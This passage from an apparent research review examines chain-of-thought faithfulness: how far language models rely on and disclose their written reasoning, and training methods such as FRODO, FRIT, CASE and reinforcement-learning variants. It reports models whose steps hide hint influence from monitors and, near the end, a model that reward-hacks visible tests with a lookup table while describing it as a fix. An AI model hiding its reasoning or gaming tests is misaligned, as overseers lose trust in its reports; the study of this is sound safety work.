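As Lanham and colleagues had acknowledged, such a chain could still be accurate. The essay compares the inserted-mistake test to a psychology experiment in which a machine forces someone to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. The person will probably say "French", which contradicts the forced statement but is hardly evidence that they hide their real reasons. More questions are this easy for larger models, so they would look less faithful on such tests even if they were no more prone to rationalize than smaller ones.

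This explanation cannot cover every case. On LogiQA with reordered options, Llama 2 70B gave the same answer with and without steps on 53% of questions, but its answer with steps was right on only 39%. At least 14% of the questions must therefore have received the same wrong answer both times, so the model cannot have solved them correctly without the steps. It may have made the same reasoning error twice, or two guesses may have matched by chance. The tables don't show which happened, or how the model reached its correct answers.

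Bentham and colleagues suggested looking inside the model. A capable model might hold the information from its reasoning steps in its parameters and use it even when it doesn't write the steps out. If so, disturbing those parameters should damage the answer more than disturbing random ones.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Marasović and a fourth researcher (2025) later tried something close to this in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They trained a model to forget the content of one written step and then checked whether its direct answer changed. If it did, the answer had probably drawn on the same information as the step. In tests of four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, forgetting a key step often changed the answer. As Zaman and Srivastava point out, the method works only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and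 without a chain of thought, which are the cases that S cannot explain.

These results show that a model's written steps can often reflect what it knows even when its answer does not change. They do not prove that the model reasoned in the order it wrote down, and trying to erase one step may also damage related knowledge. The steps that mattered most by this test were often not the ones people found most convincing as explanations.

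### What was left of the size result

Among capable models, S still rose with size after correcting for letter preference. Averaged over the eight tests, S went from 58% for Llama 2 7B to 65% for the 70B model when the options stayed in the same order, and from 48% to 62% when the order changed. The correction made the trend steeper because it lowered the smaller model's score more.

In Pythia, the smallest models' apparently low reliance on their stated reasoning was mostly a preference for certain answer letters. Bentham and colleagues could not check whether this was also true of Anthropic's smallest models. It could be, since a model that cannot use its reasoning steps may well default to a preferred letter. In that case, the 13B model's apparent advantage over smaller models would be weak evidence about the quality of its reasoning.

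The advice to choose a smaller model is also harder to defend. With the options in different orders, moving from Llama 2 70B to 13B lowers S from 62% to 53%, so the model changes its answer more often and relies more on its reasoning. But average accuracy with steps also falls from 62% to 53%, and the 13B model's steps improve its accuracy by less than 2 points on average, so most of its changed answers bring no benefit.

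Neither paper established that larger models rationalize more. Bentham and colleagues left open whether larger models are less faithful or whether existing methods cannot find evidence of their faithfulness. Later work supports the view that larger models often reach their answer early. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on MMLU, the larger the model, the more accurately researchers could read its final answer from its internal state at the start of its reasoning. Models could reach their answer early on most of the eight tests because they could answer many of the questions without any steps. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task that models could not do without writing out their steps, and found that reliance on those steps increased with size.

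## 2024 to 2025: training small models to use their reasoning

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggested that training might produce more faithful and more accurate reasoning than prompting. *Making Reasoning Matter*, published in February 2024 by Paul, West and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, was the first detailed test of that idea on small models. They measured how much twelve existing models relied on their written steps, then trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to rely on them more. They reported gains in both reliance and accuracy.

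### Direct and indirect effects

The measure comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces an effect. A question can influence the answer through the written steps (the indirect effect) or independently of them (the direct effect).

One of the paper's examples is the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" GPT-4 reasoned that Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan the Roman god of fire, so the answer is no. The experimenters then had GPT-4 change the question so that the answer would change. It replaced Vulcan with Neptune, another sea god, and wrote new steps that lead to "yes". The experimenters could then pair either question with either set of steps.

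| Question about | Steps about | Answer if the model follows the steps | Answer if the model follows the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | Vulcan | No | No |
| Vulcan | Neptune | Yes | No |
| Neptune | Vulcan | No | Yes |

*The three combinations needed to measure both effects.*

If x₀ and r₀ are the original question and steps, and x₁ and r₁ the changed ones, then

indirect effect = accuracy(x₀, r₀) − accuracy(x₀, r₁)

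direct effect = accuracy(x₀, r₀) − accuracy(x₁, r₀)

The right answer is always the answer to the original question, which here is "no". A large indirect effect means the model relies on its reasoning steps.

Because the measure subtracts one accuracy from another, it also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If the altered steps happen to turn a wrong answer into a right one, the indirect effect goes down. Suppose a model is right on a share a of yes-or-no questions, and the altered steps flip a share s of its answers, right and wrong alike. Then

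indirect effect = s(2a − 1)

If the steps flip half the answers, the indirect effect is 20 points for a model with 70% accuracy and 40 points for a model with 90% accuracy, although both rely on their steps equally.

In the paper's StrategyQA results, GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 40.0 points and ChatGPT 15.3, but GPT-4 also answered more questions correctly (93.5% against 69.2%). Under the assumption above, the altered steps flipped about 46% of GPT-4's answers and 40% of ChatGPT's, so most of the gap in indirect effect would come from the difference in accuracy.

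Paul and colleagues also found that on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, ChatGPT's indirect effect fell from 65.6 points on two-step problems to 25 on seven-step problems. They concluded that longer reasoning is less faithful. But longer problems are usually harder, so the model probably got fewer of them right to begin with, which left less room for its accuracy to fall.

### When a model corrects the altered steps

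For GSM8K, the experimenters replaced the numbers in each problem.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Indirect effect (points) | Direct effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |

*Results of Paul and colleagues on GSM8K.*

ChatGPT looks much more faithful here, but the researchers read the outputs and found that GPT-4 was treating the altered steps as incorrect and then writing correct ones.

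In the parking-lot problem, where 2 cars join the 3 already there, altered steps might start with 4 cars and arrive at 6. GPT-4 often detected this mismatch with the question, while ChatGPT usually followed the steps to a wrong answer. ChatGPT's direct effect of 1 point means that it also kept giving the old answer when the numbers in the question changed but the steps did not. It relied heavily on the steps but did little to check them against the question. As with the open corrections in Jia and Mu's experiment, GPT-4's low score does not show that it ignored the steps.

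The measure can also penalize a model for reading closely. One StrategyQA question asks whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without resting. The bird can cover 15,000 km and the distance is 7,670 km, so the answer is yes. The altered steps said that the albatross could not make the flight if the distance were more than 15,000 km. GPT-4 and ChatGPT switched to no, but Llama 3 70B still answered yes, which the paper marks as a failure to follow the steps. Llama's answer was consistent with the altered steps, though, because they never claimed that the distance was that long.

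*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that researchers generally treated a right answer after a flawed step as a sign of unfaithfulness. Its annotators sorted these cases by whether the model recovered from the error openly or silently, as Jia and Mu later did.

### FRODO

The training method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first writes the reasoning steps, and the second reads the question and the steps and gives the answer.

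GPT-3.5 supplied the training material. For each question x, it wrote correct steps r₊ as well as bad ones r₋, which either led to a different answer or were irrelevant. The first model learned to imitate the correct steps, and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train on pairs of better and worse texts without the separate reward model that reinforcement learning often needs. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

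−log σ(f(x, r₊) − f(x, r₋))

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and f measures how much more likely the model has become to write a text than it was before this stage. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the correct steps over the bad ones.

The second model has three losses. In these, y₊ is the correct answer and y₋ is the answer that the counterfactual steps lead to.

The language-model loss, −log P(y₊ | x, r₊), rewards the correct answer after correct steps. Ordinary fine-tuning uses this loss alone.

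The counterfactual loss, −log P(y₋ | x, r₋), trains the model to give a different answer to the same question when the reasoning steps are counterfactual. Given the question about Vulcan and steps claiming that he and Poseidon have similar roles, the model should answer "yes". A model that has memorized the answer to the question cannot do well on both losses.

The margin-ranking loss compares the model's score h for the correct answer after each set of steps:

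max(0, 1 − [h(x, r₊, y₊) − h(x, r₋, y₊)])

It reaches zero once the correct steps raise the score of the correct answer by at least 1 compared with the counterfactual steps. (The paper prints the difference with a plus sign, which would reward the opposite behavior and is presumably a misprint.)

The counterfactual loss trains the second model to follow the first model's steps even when a false step leads to a wrong answer, unlike GPT-4 on GSM8K. This should make the answer depend more on the steps, but accuracy then depends on how good those steps are.

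### FRODO's accuracy and reliance

The main accuracy experiment used T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, in both roles.

| Method | StrategyQA (%) | QuaRel (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | QASC (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 57.6 | 74.6 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuning on steps and answers | 63.6 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 66.6 |
| FRODO | 68.4 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 71.6 |
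| FRODO without DPO | 66.2 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| FRODO without counterfactual loss | 65.2 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 60.1 | 68.5 |
| FRODO without margin-ranking loss | 65.5 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 62.1 | 68.8 |

*Accuracy of T5-large in Paul and colleagues' experiment. QuaRel asks how one quantity affects another, and QASC asks science questions that combine facts.*

FRODO beat ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning steps by 4.8, 5.7, 4.7 and 4.8 points, an average of 5.0. The paper's text gives the average as 4.1, which doesn't match its table. Removing the counterfactual loss lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, removing the margin-ranking loss lowered it by 2.8, and removing DPO lowered it by nearly 2. The two losses meant to increase the model's reliance on its steps therefore contributed more to accuracy than DPO, which trains it to write better steps.

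FRODO also helped larger models. Averaged over the four tests, it beat fine-tuning on steps by 9.3 points with T5-3B, 6.2 with Llama 2 7B and 3.7 with Mistral 7B.

Paul and colleagues measured reliance on T5-3B, using steps written by GPT-4.

| Method | Indirect effect, StrategyQA (points) | Indirect effect, QuaRel (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on steps and answers | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
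| FRODO without counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without margin-ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

*Reliance of T5-3B on the written steps.*

The counterfactual loss again mattered most. But the 2-point gain on QuaRel is small, and even the gain on StrategyQA may not mean that the model relies more on its reasoning. T5-3B's accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 65.1% to 82.1% with FRODO, and a more accurate model can have a larger indirect effect without changing its answer more often. Correcting for this requires the accuracies with GPT-4's steps, which the paper's tables don't give.

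The researchers mention that the reasoning steps for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer. One QuaRel question asks whether heavier or lighter soapbox cars moved faster, and GPT-3.5's steps end with "the cars that weighed less moved faster". A model can pick the right option by copying it from that sentence. Its answer would then depend entirely on the text, even though the model reached it without reasoning from the earlier steps.

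### Why these gains do not make faithfulness free

T5-large averaged only 64% when trained to answer without reasoning steps, so blocking a direct route from question to answer would remove few correct answers. The same restriction could remove many more from a model that gets 96% of ARC Easy right without steps.

The baselines were also weak. GPT-3.5, which wrote the training steps, scored 84.5% on OpenBookQA and 80.3% on QASC, 14 to 16 points above T5-large with FRODO. Rainier, an earlier method whose answering model had only ordinary fine-tuning, reached 69.7% on OpenBookQA with a model of the same size, half a point below FRODO.

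Some of the gain may come from the training data. Paul and colleagues trained FRODO only on questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, and it is unclear whether they filtered the questions the same way for the baseline, a model fine-tuned on reasoning steps. FRODO also learned from extra data from a much stronger model, in the form of counterfactual and irrelevant steps. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the same extra data without the losses that reward relying on the reasoning steps.

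The reliance test closely resembled the training. FRODO was trained to change its answer when a GPT model's counterfactual steps supported a different one, and the test measured the same behavior. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model uses its own unaltered steps. The second model also still receives the question, so it can bypass the steps.

The paper defines faithfulness as "how reliably the model uses its reasoning steps to arrive at a correct answer". Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that the correct answer should not be used to grade faithfulness. If it is, a method that improves accuracy will also tend to look more faithful.

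### Examples, fine-tuning and edited activations

In June 2024, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ley, Tanneru and colleagues at Harvard, reported much less success with simpler methods. The group tried to make models more faithful by showing them faithful examples. They collected chains of thought and scored each with a version of the truncation test that uses the probability of the final answer instead of a yes-or-no match. They then put high-scoring chains in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them.

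Their third method, activation editing, changes a model's internal values while it runs. They trained simple classifiers to predict from these values whether a chain would score above the median. They then selected the two, four or eight parts of Llama 3 8B whose values predicted this best, and shifted those values in the direction associated with higher scores. No setting improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both AQuA and TruthfulQA, and the best settings differed between the two tests.

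Ley and colleagues conclude that prompting can raise faithfulness but often lowers accuracy. The clearest case is GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where using the highest-scoring chains of thought as examples raised its faithfulness score from 0.04 to 0.09 but lowered its accuracy from 90% to 81%, compared with an ordinary chain of thought. The low faithfulness score is unsurprising, since GPT-4 did equally well on this test without any reasoning steps.

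The full tables give weaker support for a trade-off. Prompts with examples led to higher accuracy than an ordinary chain of thought in about two-thirds of the comparisons across three models and three tests. Comparing faithful examples with randomly chosen ones from the same collection isolates the effect of selecting for faithfulness. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test, the faithful examples raised the faithfulness score by 0.01 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Neither difference is a detectable effect, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 5 points.

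Fine-tuning had one clear success, raising GPT-3.5's faithfulness score on LogiQA from 0.40 to as much as 0.51. Accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On AQuA, the same approach barely changed the faithfulness score.

For Llama 3 8B, the highest faithfulness score on LogiQA came from a baseline trained on questions and answers without reasoning. This training raised the score from 0.41 to 0.65 and accuracy from 38% to 44%. Because the training included no reasoning, the higher score more likely reflects a change in the model's confidence when it had seen only part of a reasoning chain than an improvement in faithfulness.

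The same baseline explains the paper's report that fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 20%. Llama scored 75% after training on answers alone, and between 50% and 61% after fine-tuning on chains of thought. Before any training, it scored 56% with an ordinary chain of thought. Compared with that score, fine-tuning on chains changed accuracy by anywhere from a 6-point loss to a 5-point gain.

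### FRIT

*FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) has the model produce its own training examples, whereas FRODO needed a stronger model to write them. The method tests each step in a reasoning chain by replacing it with an unrelated fact in the same style and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes, the step counts as important. If it doesn't, the method deletes that step and everything after it, and the model rewrites the rest until it reaches the original answer again. Every step in the resulting chain has passed the test.

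The method pairs this chain with an unfaithful one, made by inserting an irrelevant fact into the original. Both have the same final answer, and DPO trains the model to prefer the first. No step checks whether that answer is correct.

Training can make these labels outdated, because whether a step matters depends on the model's current behavior. Swaroop and colleagues call this faithfulness drift. To limit it, they generated new pairs at the start of each of three training rounds.

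| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Important steps before (%) | Important steps after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 35.0 | 42.6 | 63.2 | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B, SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.2 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 27.4 | 29.8 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 91.4 | 96.0 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 95.5 | 96.0 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 44.0 | 50.0 | 39.6 | 41.1 |

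*Results of Swaroop and colleagues, averaged over four runs.*

All twelve changes are increases, but most are too small to distinguish from chance. Of the faithfulness gains, only Mistral's 3.4-point rise on GSM8K is convincing, and the other five are within about one standard error. Two of the accuracy gains are convincing, both on GSM8K.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the higher accuracy is an "emergent property" of greater faithfulness. The Qwen results on GSM8K make this doubtful, since accuracy rose by 4.6 points while the share of important steps hardly changed. Every rejected chain contained an irrelevant fact, so the training may have taught the models to stay on topic, which could improve accuracy even if their answers depended no more on the steps than before.

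The share of important steps is also a questionable measure. The models chose their words partly at random, so rewriting the end of a chain could change the answer even if the replaced step had not mattered. The test has no control in which the original step stays and the model rewrites only what follows. Mistral's scores on StrategyQA suggest this is a real problem. Its accuracy was 27.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so many of its answers must have been unusable. Yet its share of important steps was highest on this dataset, at 83.9%.

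Like the earlier tests that alter the steps, this one gives a lower score to a model that ignores or corrects the altered step. This may be why Qwen, the more accurate model, looks much less faithful than Mistral on every test.

### FRODO on newer models

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (July 2026) compared FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning on three more capable models. The fine-tuning used only chains with correct answers, one of the recipes from the Harvard study. The four tests were ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA.

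| Model | No further training (%) | Fine-tuning on correct chains (%) | FRODO (%) | CASE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1 | 75.2 | 70.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| Average | 70.3 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 74.9 |

*Average accuracy over the four tests, calculated from the results for each.*

In tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues, FRODO trailed ordinary fine-tuning by 4.1 points, after leading it by 5 points in 2024. Its largest gain over the untrained models was on LogiQA, where DeepSeek's small model rose from 26.0%, about chance, to 41.6%. On ARC Easy, FRODO lowered Llama's accuracy from 92.2% to 81.4%. This fits the idea that the method reduces accuracy more when a model already answers more questions correctly. Wang, Yao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so they may not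 have found FRODO's best settings.

FRODO also transferred badly to new tasks. After training on StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ARC Easy fell from 96.4% to 67.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 96.4%. Paul and colleagues had reported that, with T5-3B, FRODO transferred better than the baseline by 2 to 3 points.

FRODO made Llama rely more on its reasoning steps by one measure and less by two others. After FRODO training on StrategyQA, Llama changed 99% of its answers when given counterfactual steps, up from 61%. But it changed only 38% when all the steps were replaced with dots, down from 71%, and its truncation score fell from 0.32 to 0.19. The model had apparently learned to follow a complete argument for another answer, which its training rewarded, but could more often reach its usual answer when the steps were missing.

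CASE, the paper's proposed method, also trains on counterfactual steps. It adds some examples in which the question says that a professor favors a wrong answer, and others in which the question is missing. The steps and the correct answer stay the same in both. When the trained model writes its answer, a mask on its attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text) blocks direct access to the question but not to the steps or the answer options. For true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question, because the model has to identify the statement it is judging.

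The mask had almost no effect on the trained models' accuracy, which averaged 74.9% with and without it. It lowered the untrained models' accuracy by about 0.9 points on average and by 6.2 points in the worst case. So training seems to have removed most of the loss in accuracy caused by the mask, at least on these tests.

Information from the question can still get past the mask. The model read the question while writing the steps, and its internal values for those steps can carry information that the visible text does not contain. The researchers therefore also deleted the question and had the trained Llama answer from the text of the steps and the options. Accuracy was 0.6 points lower than with the mask on ARC Easy and 1.2 points lower on ARC Challenge, both within chance for 500 questions. Even in this test, the steps may just state an answer that the model had already chosen.

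All of these methods train models to use their reasoning steps, but not to disclose what shaped those steps. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) targets disclosure. It adds a cue to the question and gives the model's chain of thought to a second language model, which has to predict what the first would answer without the cue. Training favors chains that lead to correct predictions, so a chain that hides the cue's influence should do worse even if the answer follows from every step.

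## 2025 to 2026: reinforcement learning with and without a faithfulness objective

Most of the methods in the previous section trained small models on prepared examples of good and bad reasoning. Developers of reasoning models rely more on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own steps and learns from the rewards it receives. In outcome-only training, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

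The studies below mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several responses, often eight. A program scores each one, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. If all the responses get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

This reward could make a model rely on its reasoning steps more or less. A model that needs the steps to get the answer right should learn to write better ones and use them. But if a model can learn to answer without them, nothing in the reward keeps the steps informative.

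### Higher accuracy with emptier steps

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to the steps. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model without any reasoning training, and gave it 20,000 practice questions for each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. Their measure of reliance is a finer version of the truncation test:

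causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS measures how far apart two probabilities are. The score is 0 if cutting the chain short never changes the probability of the answer.

Their second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the steps. They delete the answer from the chain and have another language model work out an answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the two answers match.

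Outcome-only training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. About half the tasks went each way, so the training had no consistent effect on how much answers relied on the reasoning. Some declines were extreme. Another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" on the number puzzle futoshiki, a placeholder copied from the prompt.

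Yu and colleagues trained the 3B model again with a prompt that made it answer immediately, to see whether the steps contributed anything. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote steps was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Low reliance on the steps therefore mostly meant that the model had learned to do the task without writing anything useful.

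Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In a separate test on hard competition math, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, though, the gain in accuracy was barely related to the change in causal importance.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, report a clearer conflict. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on counting, spatial relations and, in some runs, geometry. Its accuracy rose during training, while the share of responses whose steps were correct and agreed with the answer generally fell. They call this an accuracy–faithfulness trade-off.

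By "faithfulness" they mean only that the final answer agrees with the conclusion of the steps, as judged by another language model. (Other papers use "faithful" for answers that agree with retrieved documents. That is different from both reliance and disclosure, so their accuracy gains do not bear on the question here.)

Agreement between a model's steps and its answer is weak evidence that the answer depends on the steps, since a rationalization also agrees with its answer. Disagreement is stronger evidence that it does not, because a model that reasons to "left" and then answers "right" has not taken its answer from the text. Zhao and colleagues found many such cases when they started a model's chain with a false statement. Several open models still answered correctly, but their steps often kept supporting the wrong option. Jia and Mu distinguished this silent bypass from open correction.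 The models that best resisted the false start were also the most inconsistent.

These models may not have needed their reasoning steps. When the experimenters cut the reasoning short with an empty remark, accuracy fell in 12 of 25 comparisons and rose in another 12. The conflict is also not universal. Two closed reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent on the same tests.

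### A "free gift" that depends on the training data

Earlier work had reported that early in outcome-only training, a model's steps reveal more about what influenced its answers, as a free gift alongside higher accuracy. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this is with two small models that had already learned to write long chains of thought. They added hints to questions and had another model, the monitor, read the steps to detect when a hint had influenced the answer. The score is

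monitorability = share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 60% of influenced answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

| Training questions | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change, steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
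| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Math | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

*Change in monitorability in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, averaged over two models and a subset of the tests.*

The gains came early, but the first column probably overstates them because it uses the best of several noisy scores from the first 300 training steps. Training on science questions made the larger model's reasoning steps less revealing on some tests.

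Monitorability did not always rise with accuracy. Training only on instructions, such as requirements about response format, gave the largest early gain in monitorability without the general improvement in ability that the other kinds of training brought. In the other runs, the correlation between accuracy and monitorability was positive on some subjects and negative on others.

This only partly contradicts the less favorable results. Xiong and colleagues measured disclosure, whereas causal importance measures reliance. They attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, and they did not find that answers depended more on the steps after training. Unlike Qwen2.5-3B, their models had already learned to write long chains, so training had better steps to reinforce.

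### Better examples and added rewards

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes. In the 40-task experiment, steps that were vague at the start of training usually stayed vague. Yu and colleagues therefore took eight tasks on which both of their measures had ended near zero and first trained the model on the steps, without the answers, from a few solutions by o3-mini, a stronger model.

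| Example solutions | Causal importance after reinforcement learning | Sufficiency after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

*Approximate averages over the eight tasks.*

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger example sets. The model could have used reasoning steps to do much better on these tasks, but it had not learned how from outcome-only training. As with FRODO, some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge of the tasks rather than from greater reliance on the steps.

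Yu and colleagues also tried to improve the steps without outside examples, by adding one of their measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + β × causal importance

or

reward = score for the answer + α × sufficiency

Rewarding either causal importance or sufficiency raised that measure and generally raised the other too. Final accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only training. One chart shows outcome-only training slightly ahead, so the researchers ran the causal-importance version three more times. They found no lasting difference, though the model with the added reward learned more slowly at first. They didn't repeat the sufficiency version because every training response required paid calls to another model.

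A higher score is weak evidence when the model was trained to raise it. These formulas also give the bonus for wrong answers. A model could increase its sufficiency by repeating the question in its steps. The experimenters checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the gain remained. The rise in sufficiency after training on causal importance is better evidence, since the reward did not include sufficiency.

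The added rewards gave the model no new knowledge of the tasks. Where the model initially got almost no answers right, the rewards made its reasoning steps more concrete but did not reliably raise accuracy.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They treat reasoning as a flow of information from the prompt P to the chain of thought C to the answer A. In faithful reasoning, everything that matters to the answer goes through the chain. An unfaithful model also uses a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. They define three properties:

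sufficiency: H(A | C) is low

completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

necessity: A depends causally on C

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the chain is known. A chain that contains only "apply the usual rule" leaves a lot of uncertainty, so it is not sufficient. I(P; A | C) is how much the prompt still reveals about the answer once the chain is known. If a model answers 40 because the prompt includes a professor's guess of 40, and its chain omits that number, the chain is incomplete. Necessity means the same thing as reliance in this reference.

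A chain can have one property without the others. For example, a chain that contains a full solution the model does not use is sufficient but not necessary.

Completeness overlaps with disclosure but is a weaker requirement. If the chain ends with "so the answer is 40", a reader can predict the answer from the chain alone, and seeing the prompt as well doesn't help. The chain is therefore sufficient and complete even if it never mentions the professor. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the chain before measuring what they call sufficiency, which is closer to completeness in this scheme. Jia and colleagues don't mention deleting the answer.

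They estimate sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the chain and recording its uncertainty. For the other two properties, they mainly use gradients, which show how strongly a small change in the model's internal representation of each token would affect its answer. If gₜ is the size of this effect for token t, then

prompt share = Σ gₜ over the prompt ÷ Σ gₜ over all tokens

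chain share = Σ gₜ over the chain ÷ Σ gₜ over all tokens

A low prompt share is meant to indicate completeness, and a high chain share is meant to indicate necessity. Both are shares of one total, so a fall in one tends to raise the other, and they are not independent evidence. A longer chain also has more tokens to add up, which could raise its share even if no single step matters more.

To validate the measures, the researchers compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3% of the time. The uncertainty and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, which hides the chain from the model and records how much its answer changes, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Because the test compared only two models, a useless measure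 would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues change only GRPO's last stage, the parameter update, so the whole prompt is still in the model's input whenever it generates an answer.

The update mask hides the prompt from the answer tokens while the update recalculates the answer's probability. The model can then learn to produce the answer only from the chain and any information in its internal values for the chain. CASE, in the previous section, uses a similar mask when the model answers.

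The gradient mask leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the answer tokens still attend to the prompt as in ordinary training. It blocks the gradient along that connection, so the update cannot directly strengthen the link from prompt to answer.

The third change, called CoT Gradient, restricts which tokens can alter the parameters. Each layer of the model multiplies its input X by a set of weights W. If m is 1 for tokens in the chain and 0 for all others, the layer computes

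Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

where ⊙ switches tokens on or off, b is a constant, and sg means that W counts as fixed in that term. The output is the same as in ordinary training, but only the chain tokens contribute directly to the change in W. The model still learns from whether its answer was correct, but it has to do so by changing how it processes the steps.

FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. It finds the small change δ that would most increase the training loss,

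δ = ε × sign(∇L)

and has the model learn with that change in place. ε sets the size of the disturbance and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A direct route from the prompt becomes less dependable, which should favor the route through the chain.

The two masks' memory use grows with the square of the text's length, so the researchers could not use them in their largest experiment. CoT Gradient and FACT need less memory.

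### Three experiments

The first experiment used arithmetic problems that came with a hint, "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. The hint was correct 75% of the time, so a model that always copied it would score 75%. With ordinary training, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, leveled off at about 75% and followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning steps mentioned the hinted number rarely and erratically.

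All four changes made the hinted number appear in the steps much more often. Models trained with most of these changes still leveled off near 75%, so they were probably using the hint too. CoT Gradient was the exception on problems with a wrong hint, where it was clearly more accurate than ordinary training.

Counting mentions of the number can overstate disclosure because most hints were correct, so a model that solved the problem properly would also write the hinted number. The experimenters therefore altered the hint, either in the prompt or in the chain, and compared how much each change affected the answer. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the chain had at least about as large an effect as changing the prompt. FACT improved on ordinary training less consistently.

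In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs. The reward depended only on tests the model could see, so it could write a program that looked up each test's expected output instead of fixing the fault. All the versions learned to do this, and they passed nearly every test they could see but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Making the trick visible therefore neither raised nor lowered accuracy at repairing programs.

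After ordinary training, the steps covered empty inputs and similar edge cases and almost never showed the lookup table. The gradient mask was no better. With CoT Gradient, FACT and the update mask, the table appeared in the steps much more often, and CoT Gradient was the most consistent. The pattern was the same with a 12-billion-parameter model. In the paper's example, the steps present the table as "a corrected version" without mentioning cheating, though anyone reading the code could see the problem.

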